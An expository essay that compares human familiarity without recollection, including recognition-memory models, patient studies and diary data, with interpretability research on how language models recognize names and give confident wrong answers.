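# Familiarity without recollection in human memory, compared with how language models recognize names

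## What is being compared: a familiar face with no name, and a familiar name with no facts

Familiarity without recollection is being sure that one has encountered a person or thing before while remembering nothing about the earlier encounter. The standard example is from Mandler's *Recognizing* (1980). A passenger on a bus sees a man and is certain of having seen him before, but cannot place him. The passenger tries out settings (the office? television? is he the milkman?) until one fits, and the man turns out to be the butcher from the supermarket.

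Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes show something that resembles familiarity without recollection. A model can have an internal signal that a name appeared often in its training data, lack the fact that a question asks for, and still give a confident false answer. Researchers who study the internals of these models describe this with terms from psychology, such as "recognition", "familiarity" and "confabulation" (a false answer given as if known, with no intent to deceive). The shared terms may reflect a real similarity to human memory or only make the two seem similar.

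### The man on the bus

Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, without any detail about it coming to mind. Recollection is the retrieval of specific details of an earlier encounter, such as where and when it happened. Mandler argued that familiarity alone can never tell anyone who a person is. He wrote instead of "identification" through a retrieval process, and treated the passenger's search through possible settings as a way to identify the man. The question "Do I know him from work?" narrows the search without identifying him, but "Do I know him from the supermarket?", together with the man's face, is specific enough for the passenger to remember that he is the butcher.

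He also warned that the butcher example, which is meant to separate familiarity from retrieval, is unusual. Familiarity without any retrieval is infrequent in everyday life and seems to be absent in the laboratory, because the two processes normally run in parallel and both contribute to the judgment. Some theories of recognition do not assume two processes.

The story is older than Mandler's paper. MacLeod (2020), in *The Butcher on the Bus*, traced it to a 1953 textbook by Charles Osgood, in which a well-dressed stranger says hello in a theater line and turns out to be the man from the meat market. Mandler received his doctorate from Yale that same year, and MacLeod wonders whether he had read the book and remembered the butcher but forgotten where he came from, which would itself be a case of familiarity without recollection. William James had already written of both familiarity and recollection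 in 1890, when he described a painting on a friend's wall that he was sure he had seen before.

The distinction between episodic and semantic memory matters just as much for the comparison with machines. Episodic memory is memory for events in one's own life, like last Tuesday's wait at the meat counter. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that George Orwell wrote *1984*, which most people know without remembering when they learned it. Endel Tulving introduced the distinction into experimental psychology in 1972. Tulving (2002) recounts in *Episodic Memory* that he first defined episodic memory by the materials and tasks involved. Over the following decades, the definition came to depend on a self, a sense of personal time and the awareness of living through the event again. One could imagine testing a machine against the early definition, but the later one is much harder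 to meet.

Kuruvilla (2026), in *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults should move beyond accuracy alone*, defines recollection as the retrieval of contextual detail and counts remembering that the man is your butcher as an example. But that is a fact about the man, and the passenger could know it without recalling any visit to the shop. Mandler's list of what identification recovers mixes facts with memories of events: a name, a function, the settings in which one usually meets the person, and a recent encounter. Researchers ask language models almost entirely about facts, such as a birthplace, a sport, or the title of a paper, so the comparison mostly concerns the passenger's factual knowledge about the butcher rather than memories of meeting him.

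### From "Michael Jordan" to "basketball"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which adjusts it. The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

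Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions, so a later word can draw on an earlier one. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time and seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how an MLP can store a fact. One set of fixed weights spreads the list over a larger number of units, a filter lets only some of them through, and a second set of weights adds their output back to the list. If a unit responds to "Michael" followed by "Jordan", for example, its weights in the second set can add something that stands for basketball.

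To answer which sport Michael Jordan plays, a language model has to combine both tokens of his name, because "Michael" fits millions of people and "Jordan" is also a country. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) draws together a three-step account from earlier work. First, early attention layers gather the name into its last token, so that the numbers at "Jordan" represent the whole name. Then MLP layers, mostly early ones, add facts about him to that token. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt retrieves the attribute needed to answer the question, and the model writes "Basketball".

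The evidence for this outline is fairly good. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found much the same arrangement in two of Google's Gemma 2 models by copying activations from a run on a known name into a run on an unknown one and checking where this restored the right answer. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports two active sites in every language model it covers: early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last token. It also reports that in three LLaVA-type models, only the late site was active when an image replaced the name. This suggests that the early layers, which retrieve facts about a written name, don't do so for a pictured person. Two other models that accept images used both sites.

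This sequence is simplified. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that could still produce a fact in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they swapped in activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and treated a layer as dispensable if the model still answered "German". For most facts, the smallest set contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one backup route, which was deeper and longer than the normal one. A model therefore doesn't retrieve a fact at any single layer, and it is imprecise to speak of the moment when it "remembers".

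An invented name enters a language model in the same way as a known one. Attention can still gather its tokens, but the MLP layers should have little to add. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the invented name Michael Batkin. They gave it the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which calls for a sport whatever the name is. Run as a plain text predictor, the model answered "pickleball". When asked the question as a chat assistant, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person. The researchers attribute the difference to later training, which discourages guessing in the assistant role.

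Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, looks more directly at what is missing by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a nearly identical one and translating the difference into words from the model's vocabulary. The small model Phi-2 gave specific answers for both a real and a made-up person. It completed a sentence about Nikola Tesla's invention with "Tesla coil", and one about the made-up Ludvig von Vogelkirche with "first practical electric motor". But the Tesla side of the difference gave words such as "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche side gave only pieces of the name itself ("Vog", "von"). The contrast held in a check with real and made-up names of equal length.

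Phi-2 put New Zealand's Mount Cook at its real height of 3,724 meters and the made-up Mount Silverhorn at roughly 2,800. Tuomi measured entropy, or how widely the model spread probability across possible next tokens, and got 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the made-up one. The gap was much larger for the inventors, so higher entropy often signals a made-up name, but not reliably. These are a few chosen cases in one small model, and a word's absence from the readout doesn't prove that the model contains nothing corresponding to it.

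Neither Jordan nor Batkin is quite like the man on the bus, since Jordan is both familiar and known and Batkin is neither. Lindsey and colleagues tested a familiar name with a missing fact by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher and one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not name one. The team traced the difference in part to internal features that respond to known names and suppress the assistant's default "can't answer" reply. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as cases where Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description is a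 little too strong for Karpathy, because the wrong answer was a deep learning paper, which fits his field. The model apparently had some facts about him but lacked the one it needed.

### Probes, features, steering and AUROC

Most of the evidence about what goes on inside models rests on four tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for name recognition, a researcher records the activations at the last token of many names, labels each name as known or unknown, and fits a formula, usually a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, that separates the two groups. If the formula also separates names that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about whether a name is known, though the model may not use that information.

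With a probe, researchers find only what they set out to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction, each a is how much of that direction is present (nearly all these amounts are zero), and b is a constant. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues found one feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on "Michael Jordan" and another active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

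The study counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped everything in between. This gives a clean contrast, but it defines "known" by the facts a model can produce, when familiarity should depend on how often the name appeared in its training data. It also discards some of the half-known names that most resemble the man on the bus.

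Steering is the test of whether a direction does anything. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running,

x_new = x + αd

and watches whether the output changes. If adding an "unknown name" direction makes a model decline questions about LeBron James, that direction can affect its behavior, which a probe alone could never establish. The size of the push needs watching, though. Ferrando and colleagues set α so that the addition was about twice as large as the activations it was added to, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions to get interesting effects. A direction that can change an answer under that much force may do a good deal less in normal running.

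AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random case from the positive group scores above a random case from the negative group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a recognition score is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three names the model answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two it gets wrong. The correctly answered name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC needs no cutoff between "recognized" and "not recognized", so it is useful for comparing studies that would draw that line in different places.

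### The comparison, and how strongly to hold it

Set side by side, the comparison looks like this:

| In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|
| A face or name feels familiar | An internal signal marks the name as recognized |
| The person recollects who it is, or where they met | The model retrieves the attribute that the question asks for |
| The person takes familiarity for knowledge and gives a wrong answer with confidence | The signal is on, the attribute is missing, and the model gives a false answer as if it were known |

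The last row has no counterpart in Mandler's bus example, because the passenger is aware of not knowing who the man is and tries to remember. The claim that people also mistake familiarity for knowledge needs separate evidence.

Recognition itself can also fail, before a model recalls any facts. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether current models bring remembered facts about public figures into tasks where they should rely on a given text. Two of its three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognize a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names. Because no such person exists, a wrong answer that follows has a different origin from the Karpathy error.

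One can hold the comparison at three strengths, and support for a weaker version doesn't carry over to a stronger one.

In its weakest form, the comparison is that people and models show the same pattern of outcomes. Both would sometimes recognize a name but fail to produce the facts, and both would be more prone to confident errors when the name is familiar than when it is unfamiliar. Researchers can test this by asking questions and scoring the answers. It could be true even if the internal processes of people and models had nothing in common.

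A stronger version of the comparison is that human memory and language models carry out the same computation. In *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory*, Cowell, Barense and Sadil (2019) separate the operation a memory system performs from the content it works on. Judging familiarity takes only a graded signal of memory strength and some way of assessing how strong it is. Recollection, they argue, combines pattern completion, an operation in which a partial cue brings back the rest of what was stored with it, with a particular kind of content. That content is a unique and arbitrary association, such as this man with that shop on that day. A model that goes from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" does something that could count as pattern completion, but it brings back a public fact that many texts repeat. For the stronger version to hold for familiarity, the model must have a graded signal that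 rises with exposure to a name, is separate from the retrieval of facts about it, and helps determine whether the model answers.

The strongest version of the comparison is that the mechanism is the same, with parts of the model corresponding to parts of the brain. Many accounts of the brain assign recollection to the hippocampus and familiarity to nearby cortex. Cowell and colleagues object to this division even for the brain, because they consider recollection and familiarity to be the phenomena to be explained, which cannot also be components of the explanation. They compare it to the mistake of nineteenth-century physiologists who broke fermentation down into reactions among fragments of molecules, and then described those reactions as "fermentation". It would be easy to repeat this mistake with a language model. Someone who finds a feature that is active on known names and labels it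 "familiarity" has only renamed what needed explaining. They still have to work out how training produced the feature and what the later layers do with it.

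## Theories of how something can be recognized without being recalled

If models and people carry out the same computation, people must also have a graded familiarity signal that is separate from recollection. Psychologists still disagree about whether they do. Most of the evidence comes from recognition tests, in which participants study a list of words and then judge whether each word in a mix of studied and new words is "old" or "new". Calling a studied word "old" is a hit, and calling a new word "old" is a false alarm. Some psychologists think hits come from two processes, familiarity and recollection, while others think they come from a single scale of memory strength.

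### One curve, two explanations

Andrew Yonelinas, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, published an influential two-process model in 1994. In this model, recollection either succeeds or fails. It succeeds for a studied word with probability R, and the participant then always answers "old". When it fails, the participant relies on familiarity, which comes in degrees. The familiarity of new words follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and studying words shifts the curve up by an amount d′ without changing its width. The participant answers "old" if a word's familiarity exceeds a criterion c, so a cautious participant has a high c. Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, write the model as

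hits = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′ − c)

false alarms = Φ(−c)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If R = 0.3, d′ = 1 and c = 0.5, participants recollect 30% of the studied words. Of the other 70%, a proportion Φ(0.5) = 0.69 are familiar enough to pass the criterion, which adds 0.48. The hit rate is therefore 0.78, and the false alarm rate is Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. About three-fifths of the hits (0.48 out of 0.78) come from familiarity without recollection.

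The rival model has no R. Every word has a single memory strength, and the curve for studied words is wider than the curve for new ones as well as higher, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Psychologists call it the unequal-variance signal-detection model. False alarms are again Φ(−c), and

hits = Φ((μ − c)/σ)

With μ = 1.48, σ = 1.25 and c = 0.5, the hit rate is again 0.78, with no recollection anywhere in the model.

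One pair of rates therefore can't decide between the models. Researchers collect more pairs by asking participants how confident they are. Counting only the "sure" responses amounts to a strict criterion, and counting the hesitant ones too amounts to a lenient one. A plot of hits against false alarms across all these criteria is a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, and the area under it is the AUROC. The two models give these curves:

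| Criterion c | False alarms, both models | Hits, dual-process | Hits, unequal-variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The two models' curves differ by at most about two percentage points when the false-alarm rate is 7% or higher. If a participant studies 100 words and has a hit rate near one half, the sampling error on that rate is about five points, so the difference is hard to detect. The models are also equally simple, since each has two free parameters besides the criterion. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* (2021) concludes that the models are just two ways of describing the same data.

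That goes a little too far, because the curves do separate at very strict criteria. But at c = 2.5, a participant who sees 100 new words will more often than not make no false alarms. Researchers can also convert both rates back into z-scores (the inverse of Φ). The unequal-variance model then gives a straight line with slope 1/σ, or 0.8 here. The dual-process model gives a bent line, with a slope of 0.89 between the two most lenient criteria in the table and 0.43 between the two strictest. Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2025), in *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, report that studies of visual working memory often find the bend. But working memory lasts for seconds, so those results may not apply to the passenger on the bus, who last saw the butcher days or weeks ago.

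Experiments usually give a lopsided ROC, while two bell curves of equal width would give a symmetrical one. Yonelinas explains the lopsidedness by recollection, which adds confident hits and very few false alarms. John Wixted, a leading advocate of the unequal-variance curve, argues instead that "oldness" brings variation of its own (summarized in Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*). If studying strengthens some words more than others, the strengths of studied words spread out, and that alone makes the ROC lopsided.

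Wixted and Stretch (2004), in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, accept that both familiarity and recollection exist. They argue that people combine the two into one total before deciding, whereas in Yonelinas's model they use one or the other. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* challenges the dual-process model's assumption that recollection is all-or-none. If recollection comes in degrees, the passenger on the bus may be recollecting faintly, with too little detail to place the man.

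Wixted's account also has gaps. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, note that nobody had yet verified a psychological explanation for the wider curve, and they ran three experiments to test the idea that words gain varying amounts of strength. The model also does poorly at explaining memory for which words appeared together or where they appeared. Wixted (2007), in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory*, acknowledges that both models describe the ROC accurately but only the dual-process model provides estimates of recollection and familiarity. Anyone who wants to measure a person's familiarity without recollection will therefore be drawn to the dual-process model, even if it is wrong.

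Such a number is also very weak evidence about experience. Smulders and colleagues estimated it for nine coal tits, small birds that hide each seed in a different place. Birds can't rate their confidence, so the researchers used the order in which the birds searched the hiding places, after checking the method on 54 people who hid coins around a lecture theater. They had predicted that the birds would rely mostly on recollection, but found that the birds relied mostly on familiarity. "Familiarity" here is a parameter that describes the shape of a curve. Researchers could fit the same kind of curve to any system that sorts old items from new ones with varying confidence, including a language model.

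### Pulling the two processes apart

Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, from 1991, has familiarity and recollection work together in one test and against each other in another. In one of Jacoby's experiments, participants first read some words and solved others as anagrams, and then heard a second set. In the inclusion test, they answered "old" to any word from either part. In the exclusion test, they answered "old" only to words they had heard. A word from the first part that feels familiar, but that the participant doesn't recollect, gets a wrong "old" in the exclusion test. If F is the probability that a word is familiar enough to accept, then for words from the first part

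inclusion = R + F − RF

exclusion = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R. If participants accept 80% of these words in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test, then R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and F = 0.30/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The equations assume that recollection and familiarity are independent, so that recollecting a word makes it neither more nor less likely to be familiar. They also assume that each process works the same way in both tests. If only independence fails, R is still 0.50, because the subtraction doesn't depend on it, but the estimate of F, the quantity of interest here, can change substantially. The same data would give F = 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 if every recollected word were also familiar, and F = 0.30 if none were.

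In the 1990s, Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman challenged the assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent by showing that estimates of the two were correlated. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout replied that averaging over people or words can create such correlations even when the processes are independent on each trial, and a later analysis by Jeffrey Rouder's group supported this reply. Curran and Hintzman also found that longer study raised recollection but, unexpectedly, lowered familiarity. Jacoby reproduced this result using Curran and Hintzman's instructions and argued that participants had been producing the first word that came to mind and then checking whether they recognized it. With instructions that discouraged this strategy, the results were again consistent with independence.

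Balota cites impressive evidence for this defense. In a review of 20 studies, dividing people's attention, testing older adults and similar comparisons changed estimates of recollection by 0.24 on average and estimates of familiarity by 0.002. But Pratte and Rouder (2012) used a version of Yonelinas's model that avoids the averaging problem because it doesn't pool data across people or words. They found that estimates of recollection and familiarity rose and fell together across conditions, and that a single process explained the data more simply. This is a stronger objection than Curran and Hintzman's, since Jacoby's reply about averaging doesn't answer it.

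Endel Tulving took a more direct approach, the remember/know procedure, in which participants who have called a word "old" then report whether they remember some detail of having seen it or just know they saw it. Tulving wanted to tell episodic from semantic memory, but most researchers now treat "remember" as a sign of recollection and "know" as a sign of familiarity. In an early experiment by John Gardiner, thinking more deeply about words during study affected "remember" reports but not "know" reports.

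The share of "know" reports isn't a direct measure of familiarity, however. A participant who both recollects a word and finds it familiar will report "remember", so "know" reports come only from words that the participant didn't recollect. Yonelinas and Jacoby therefore divide by the share of those words:

F = K/(1 − R)

If participants report "remember" for 50% of studied words and "know" for 30%, the corrected estimate of familiarity is 0.60, not 0.30. This correction can reverse a conclusion. When test items were the same size as at study, "remember" reports increased and "know" reports fell, which suggested that familiarity had declined. The corrected estimates showed an increase in familiarity, in agreement with process dissociation.

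Defenders of a single scale instead hold that people report "remember" when a word falls above a high criterion on that scale, and "know" when it falls between that criterion and a lower one (*Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, 2021). In the unequal-variance model from the table, with the "know" criterion at 0.5 and the "remember" criterion at 1.5, participants report "remember" for 49% of studied words and "know" for 29%. The correction then gives a plausible familiarity estimate of 0.29/(1 − 0.49) = 0.57, even though the model has no separate familiarity process.

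Suparna Rajaram found that briefly flashing a word just before it appeared in the test increased "know" reports but not "remember" reports, which suggested that ease of processing affects familiarity but not recollection. Tunney and Fernie (2007), in *Repetition priming affects guessing not familiarity*, ran a similar experiment with 20 people and added a "guess" option. Flashing the word then reliably increased only guesses, and only for words that participants hadn't studied. Some of what earlier studies counted as familiarity may therefore have been guessing.

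In *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?*, Taylor and Henson (2012) flashed a word with a related meaning before each test word, such as "cow" before "horse". This increased "remember" reports, but only when the researchers also flashed some of the test words themselves. One explanation they consider is that people can mistake ease of retrieval for recollection. If so, people may report remembering without having retrieved anything from the earlier event.

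Yonelinas (2001) compared process dissociation, remember/know reports and ROC curves, and got almost identical estimates of recollection and familiarity from all three. Dividing attention greatly reduced recollection but reduced familiarity less, sometimes not significantly. Thinking about a word's meaning instead of its appearance greatly increased recollection and moderately increased familiarity. The agreement gives some reason to trust remember/know reports, because people's descriptions of their memory matched their performance. It is weaker evidence that recollection and familiarity are independent, because the equations for all three methods already assume this. For example, Yonelinas's formula for hits is Jacoby's formula for inclusion with Φ(d′ − c) in place of F, the familiarity term.

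### Evidence from damaged and healthy brains

Patients provide a better test of the single-scale view. If recollection is just strong memory, damage that weakens memory should affect recollection first, and no patient should lose familiarity while keeping recollection.

Yonelinas (2025), in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, recalls expecting amnesic patients to have lost recollection but kept familiarity. The first group had lost some of both. These patients had extensive damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that contains the hippocampus and the cortex around it. The next group, survivors of cardiac arrest, had lost only recollection. Lack of oxygen during cardiac arrest tends to damage the hippocampus in particular. The patients' pacemakers ruled out scans to confirm the extent of the damage, but other researchers later found the same loss in people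 with selective damage to the hippocampus or the fornix, a bundle of fibers connected to it.

Howard Eichenbaum's group repeated the ROC experiment on rats with hippocampal damage, and the resulting figure looked so much like the earlier human data that Yonelinas mistook it for a copy. But weaker memory would also reduce recollection first, so the results from patients and rats don't rule out a single scale of memory strength. When Wais and colleagues matched patients with hippocampal damage and healthy people for memory strength, the two groups had similar ROC curves.

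A patient known as NB showed the opposite pattern, with poor familiarity and normal recollection. To treat NB's epilepsy, surgeons had removed the left perirhinal cortex, which lies beside the hippocampus, but spared the hippocampus. Stefan Köhler, Ben Bowles and colleagues tested NB with Yonelinas's methods and with a task that required very fast answers, which depend more on familiarity because it becomes available sooner than recollection. Willment and Golby (2013), in *Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted*, compare NB with patients who had the standard temporal lobe surgery for epilepsy and showed the reverse. NB's overall recognition was about as good as theirs, so a difference in memory strength is unlikely to explain the contrast.

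This result is the hardest to explain with a single scale, though much of the evidence for it comes from one person. Yonelinas cites later confirmations, including *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* (Argyropoulos, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2021), but patients who have lost only familiarity remain very rare. A few studies have also found deficits in both processes in patients with hippocampal damage. Yonelinas no longer assigns each process to one region, and describes the hippocampus and the surrounding cortex as acting together in both.

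Studies of healthy people provide more data, but the evidence is less clear. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response to each test item, and two parts of that response differ between old and new items. The first appears over the front of the head about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the item, and the second appears over the parietal lobe at about 500 to 800 milliseconds. Researchers who favor two-process theories link the early response to familiarity and the late one to recollection.

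Kwon, Rugg and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, combined 41 studies with 1,000 participants. To isolate familiarity, they compared familiar items with unrecognized ones, and to isolate recollection they compared recollected items with merely familiar ones. The average effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Brain response | Familiarity | Recollection |
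|---|---|---|
| Mid-frontal, early | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Parietal, late | 0.72 | 1.30 |

The pattern crosses over, with each response larger for a different comparison. If the brain had only one strength signal, both responses should be larger for the same comparison. Neither row shows a significant difference by itself (p = 0.16 and p = 0.08), but the crossover is significant (p = 0.005). Kwon and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the effect sizes, but not in the differences between familiarity and recollection.

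They also reanalyzed the raw recordings from six experiments. Each response was more closely tied to its expected process only in its expected time window, but the two processes didn't differ in scalp location, and most of the timing difference in the parietal response came from two of the six experiments. The parietal effect of 0.72 for familiarity is also hard to reconcile with Yonelinas's model, since a response tied to all-or-none recollection should barely appear when recollection fails. On balance, the brain evidence supports two processes, but not the clean separation between them in the 1994 model.

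### Matching a key without reading its value

Even if there are two processes, these models don't explain how a memory system could detect that something is stored without retrieving it. They treat familiarity as a number without explaining where it comes from. Taylor and Henson distinguish familiarity, a single quantity that measures how well an item matches memory, from recollection, which has to bring back at least one piece of information that the test item doesn't contain.

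Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose a mechanism that could produce both. Their memory system stores each experience as a key, which is an address used only to find the memory, and a value, which is the content. They compare the key to an entry in a book's index and the value to the information on the page. To retrieve something, the system turns the current input into a query, compares it with every key, and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

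In the simplest version, the system stores memories by adding up products of keys and values in a grid of connection strengths M:

M = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + …

Multiplying a query q by M gives the retrieved value v̂, which is the same as a weighted sum of the stored values:

v̂ = qM = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where αₙ = q·kₙ

Each α measures how well the query matches one key.

Suppose the memory holds two men. The butcher's face has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1), which stands for the supermarket. The milkman's face has the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 3), which stands for the front door. On the bus, the butcher's face produces the query (0.9, 0.1). It matches the butcher's key at 0.9 and the milkman's at 0.1. Reading out the values gives

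v̂ = 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 3) = (1.9, 1.2)

which is close to the supermarket. A stranger whose face produces the query (0.1, 0.1) matches both keys at only 0.1, and the result is a faint (0.3, 0.4).

The system computes the best match, 0.9 for the butcher and 0.1 for the stranger, before it reads any value. If it stopped there, it could recognize the butcher and not the stranger without retrieving anything else about either. Gershman and colleagues explain the butcher on the bus this way, since a query can match a key without activating its value. They extend the idea to feelings of knowing, in which people predict that they will recognize an answer they can't recall. Many standard models of memory can't separate the two steps, because they determine whether something is stored by comparing it with the stored content itself.

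Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw speculative, and the patients give one reason for caution. The theory places the keys in the hippocampus and the values in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Losing the hippocampus should therefore remove both the keys and familiarity, yet most of the patients with hippocampal damage kept their familiarity. NB poses the opposite problem, because familiarity was impaired while recollection still worked, so the keys must still have been matching. The theory could explain NB's case if NB had lost whatever turns a match into a feeling of familiarity, but it would still need a second source of familiarity, outside the hippocampus, to explain the hippocampal patients.

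### The same equations in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use keys, queries and values in their attention layers, and their success partly motivated the theory. The theory uses the same equations, but this doesn't imply that a transformer can have familiarity without recollection in the way the theory describes, because a transformer goes on to retrieve values after matching queries to keys.

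In standard attention, the network divides each match by the square root of D, the length of the key. A function called softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₙ = exp(q·kₙ/√D) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√D)

The stranger on the bus matches both keys at 0.1, so softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, and the retrieved value is (1.5, 2). A man who strongly resembled both the butcher and the milkman, with the query (0.9, 0.9), would match nine times as strongly but get the same weights and the same value. A judgment of familiarity needs the overall level of the matches, but softmax discards that level and keeps only the differences between them. It also returns a full-strength mixture of the butcher's and the milkman's details for the stranger, where the simpler version returned almost nothing.

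Attention retrieves information from the current prompt, though, while a model's knowledge of a name from training seems to be stored largely in its MLP layers. Gershman and colleagues' scheme also covers these layers. The first set of weights acts as the keys, which the input matches to different degrees, and the second set holds the values. An MLP has no softmax, so a weak match produces a weak output and the overall level of matching is preserved. But the layer multiplies each match by its value and adds everything to the model's activations, so later layers receive only the sum. An excellent match and a middling match with a large value can therefore produce the same large result.

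Trained networks are also key-value memories in a deeper sense. Irie and colleagues proved in 2022 that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a memory that stores every training input as a key and the error signal for that input as its value. On this view, the layer never loses a memory, although later memories can interfere with retrieving earlier ones. Gershman and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones with about 99% accuracy. They then trained it to tell T-shirts from trousers, and its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%. When they amplified the keys from the digit training, the network could sort digits again without retraining. The experiment is good evidence that forgetting can be a failure of retrieval. It doesn't demonstrate a sense of familiarity, since nothing in the network's output indicated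 that it had ever learned digits.

A transformer can still have a familiarity signal, but training has to build a further readout for it. Training could put the signal in the values by adding a third number to both men's, making the butcher's (2, 1, 1) and the milkman's (1, 3, 1). Without softmax, as in an MLP, the third number of the output is then the sum of the matches, which is 1.0 for the butcher and 0.2 for the stranger. A later layer could use it as a measure of familiarity. In attention, the third number would be 1 for everyone, because the weights always add up to 1. It could vary only if the layer also had a default key to compare against, with a constant match and a value whose third number is 0.

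The features for known names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, and that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, may be readouts of this kind. If so, a language model retrieves familiarity alongside the facts, whereas in Gershman and colleagues' theory familiarity comes before retrieval. The third number also doesn't depend on the other two, so a value of (0, 0, 1) would mark a name as familiar without supplying any facts about it.

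## Human studies of people and names that are recognized but not placed

Research on how people recognize each other is a closer human counterpart to name recognition in language models than word-list experiments are. In a word-list experiment, participants already know what every word means, and they use familiarity only to judge whether "table" was on the list they read ten minutes earlier. For a language model, the problem is whether it recognizes the name "Andrej Karpathy" and which facts about him it can produce. Psychologists who study person recognition work on nearly the same problem, since their tests show participants a face or a name and have them give a fact about the person, such as an occupation.

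Most of these tests start from a face, while a language model usually starts from a written name. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a name can trigger familiarity at least as well as a face can. People often complain that they remember faces but forget names. Burton, Jenkins and Robertson (2019), in *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face*, point out that in everyday life people have to recognize the face but recall the name, and recall is harder. They had 24 students study the faces and names of 40 strangers and then tested recognition of both. The students were right on 85% of the names and 73% of the faces, even when the test used the same photo they had studied. There was no such difference for celebrities.

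### Seven weeks of failures to recognize people

Young, Hay and Ellis published a diary study of everyday recognition failures in 1985. They recruited 22 people at Lancaster University, mostly students, who wrote down every error or difficulty in recognizing someone as soon as possible after it happened. The researchers treated the first week as practice and analyzed the remaining seven. Psychology Explains the World's *A Diary Study of Face Recognition* gives the counts:

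| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The participant took one person for another | 314 |
| The person seemed familiar, but nothing else came to mind | 233 |
| The participant remembered some facts, but not the full details (such as the name) | 190 |
| The participant failed to recognize a familiar person | 114 |
| The participant was unsure whether it was a particular person | 35 |
| Other, including 9 wrong names | 36 |
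| Total | 922 |

Some sources, such as Wells (2000), *How do we recognise faces?*, give the total as 1,008. This matches the 922 incidents plus 86 in which one person merely resembled another.

The 233 incidents in the second row are real-life versions of the butcher on the bus. Every participant reported at least one, and they averaged about three every two weeks. Students see many people in a day, so this rate fits Mandler's view that familiarity without any retrieval is infrequent. When participants managed to place the person, it was someone they didn't know very well in 87% of cases and someone they didn't see often in 83%. Sometimes the feeling was wrong. One participant waved back at a woman who looked familiar, then realized she was a stranger waving at someone else.

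No participant recalled a name without knowing anything else about the person. If such cases made up one in 300 recorded difficulties, 922 independent records would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The records weren't fully independent, since each participant contributed about 40, but the absence is still striking.

Participants who found someone merely familiar knew they couldn't place the person. When participants mistook one familiar person for another, however, they were highly certain in 62% of cases. These mistakes resemble Claude's wrong answer about Karpathy more closely than the butcher example does, because the participants had an answer and believed it.

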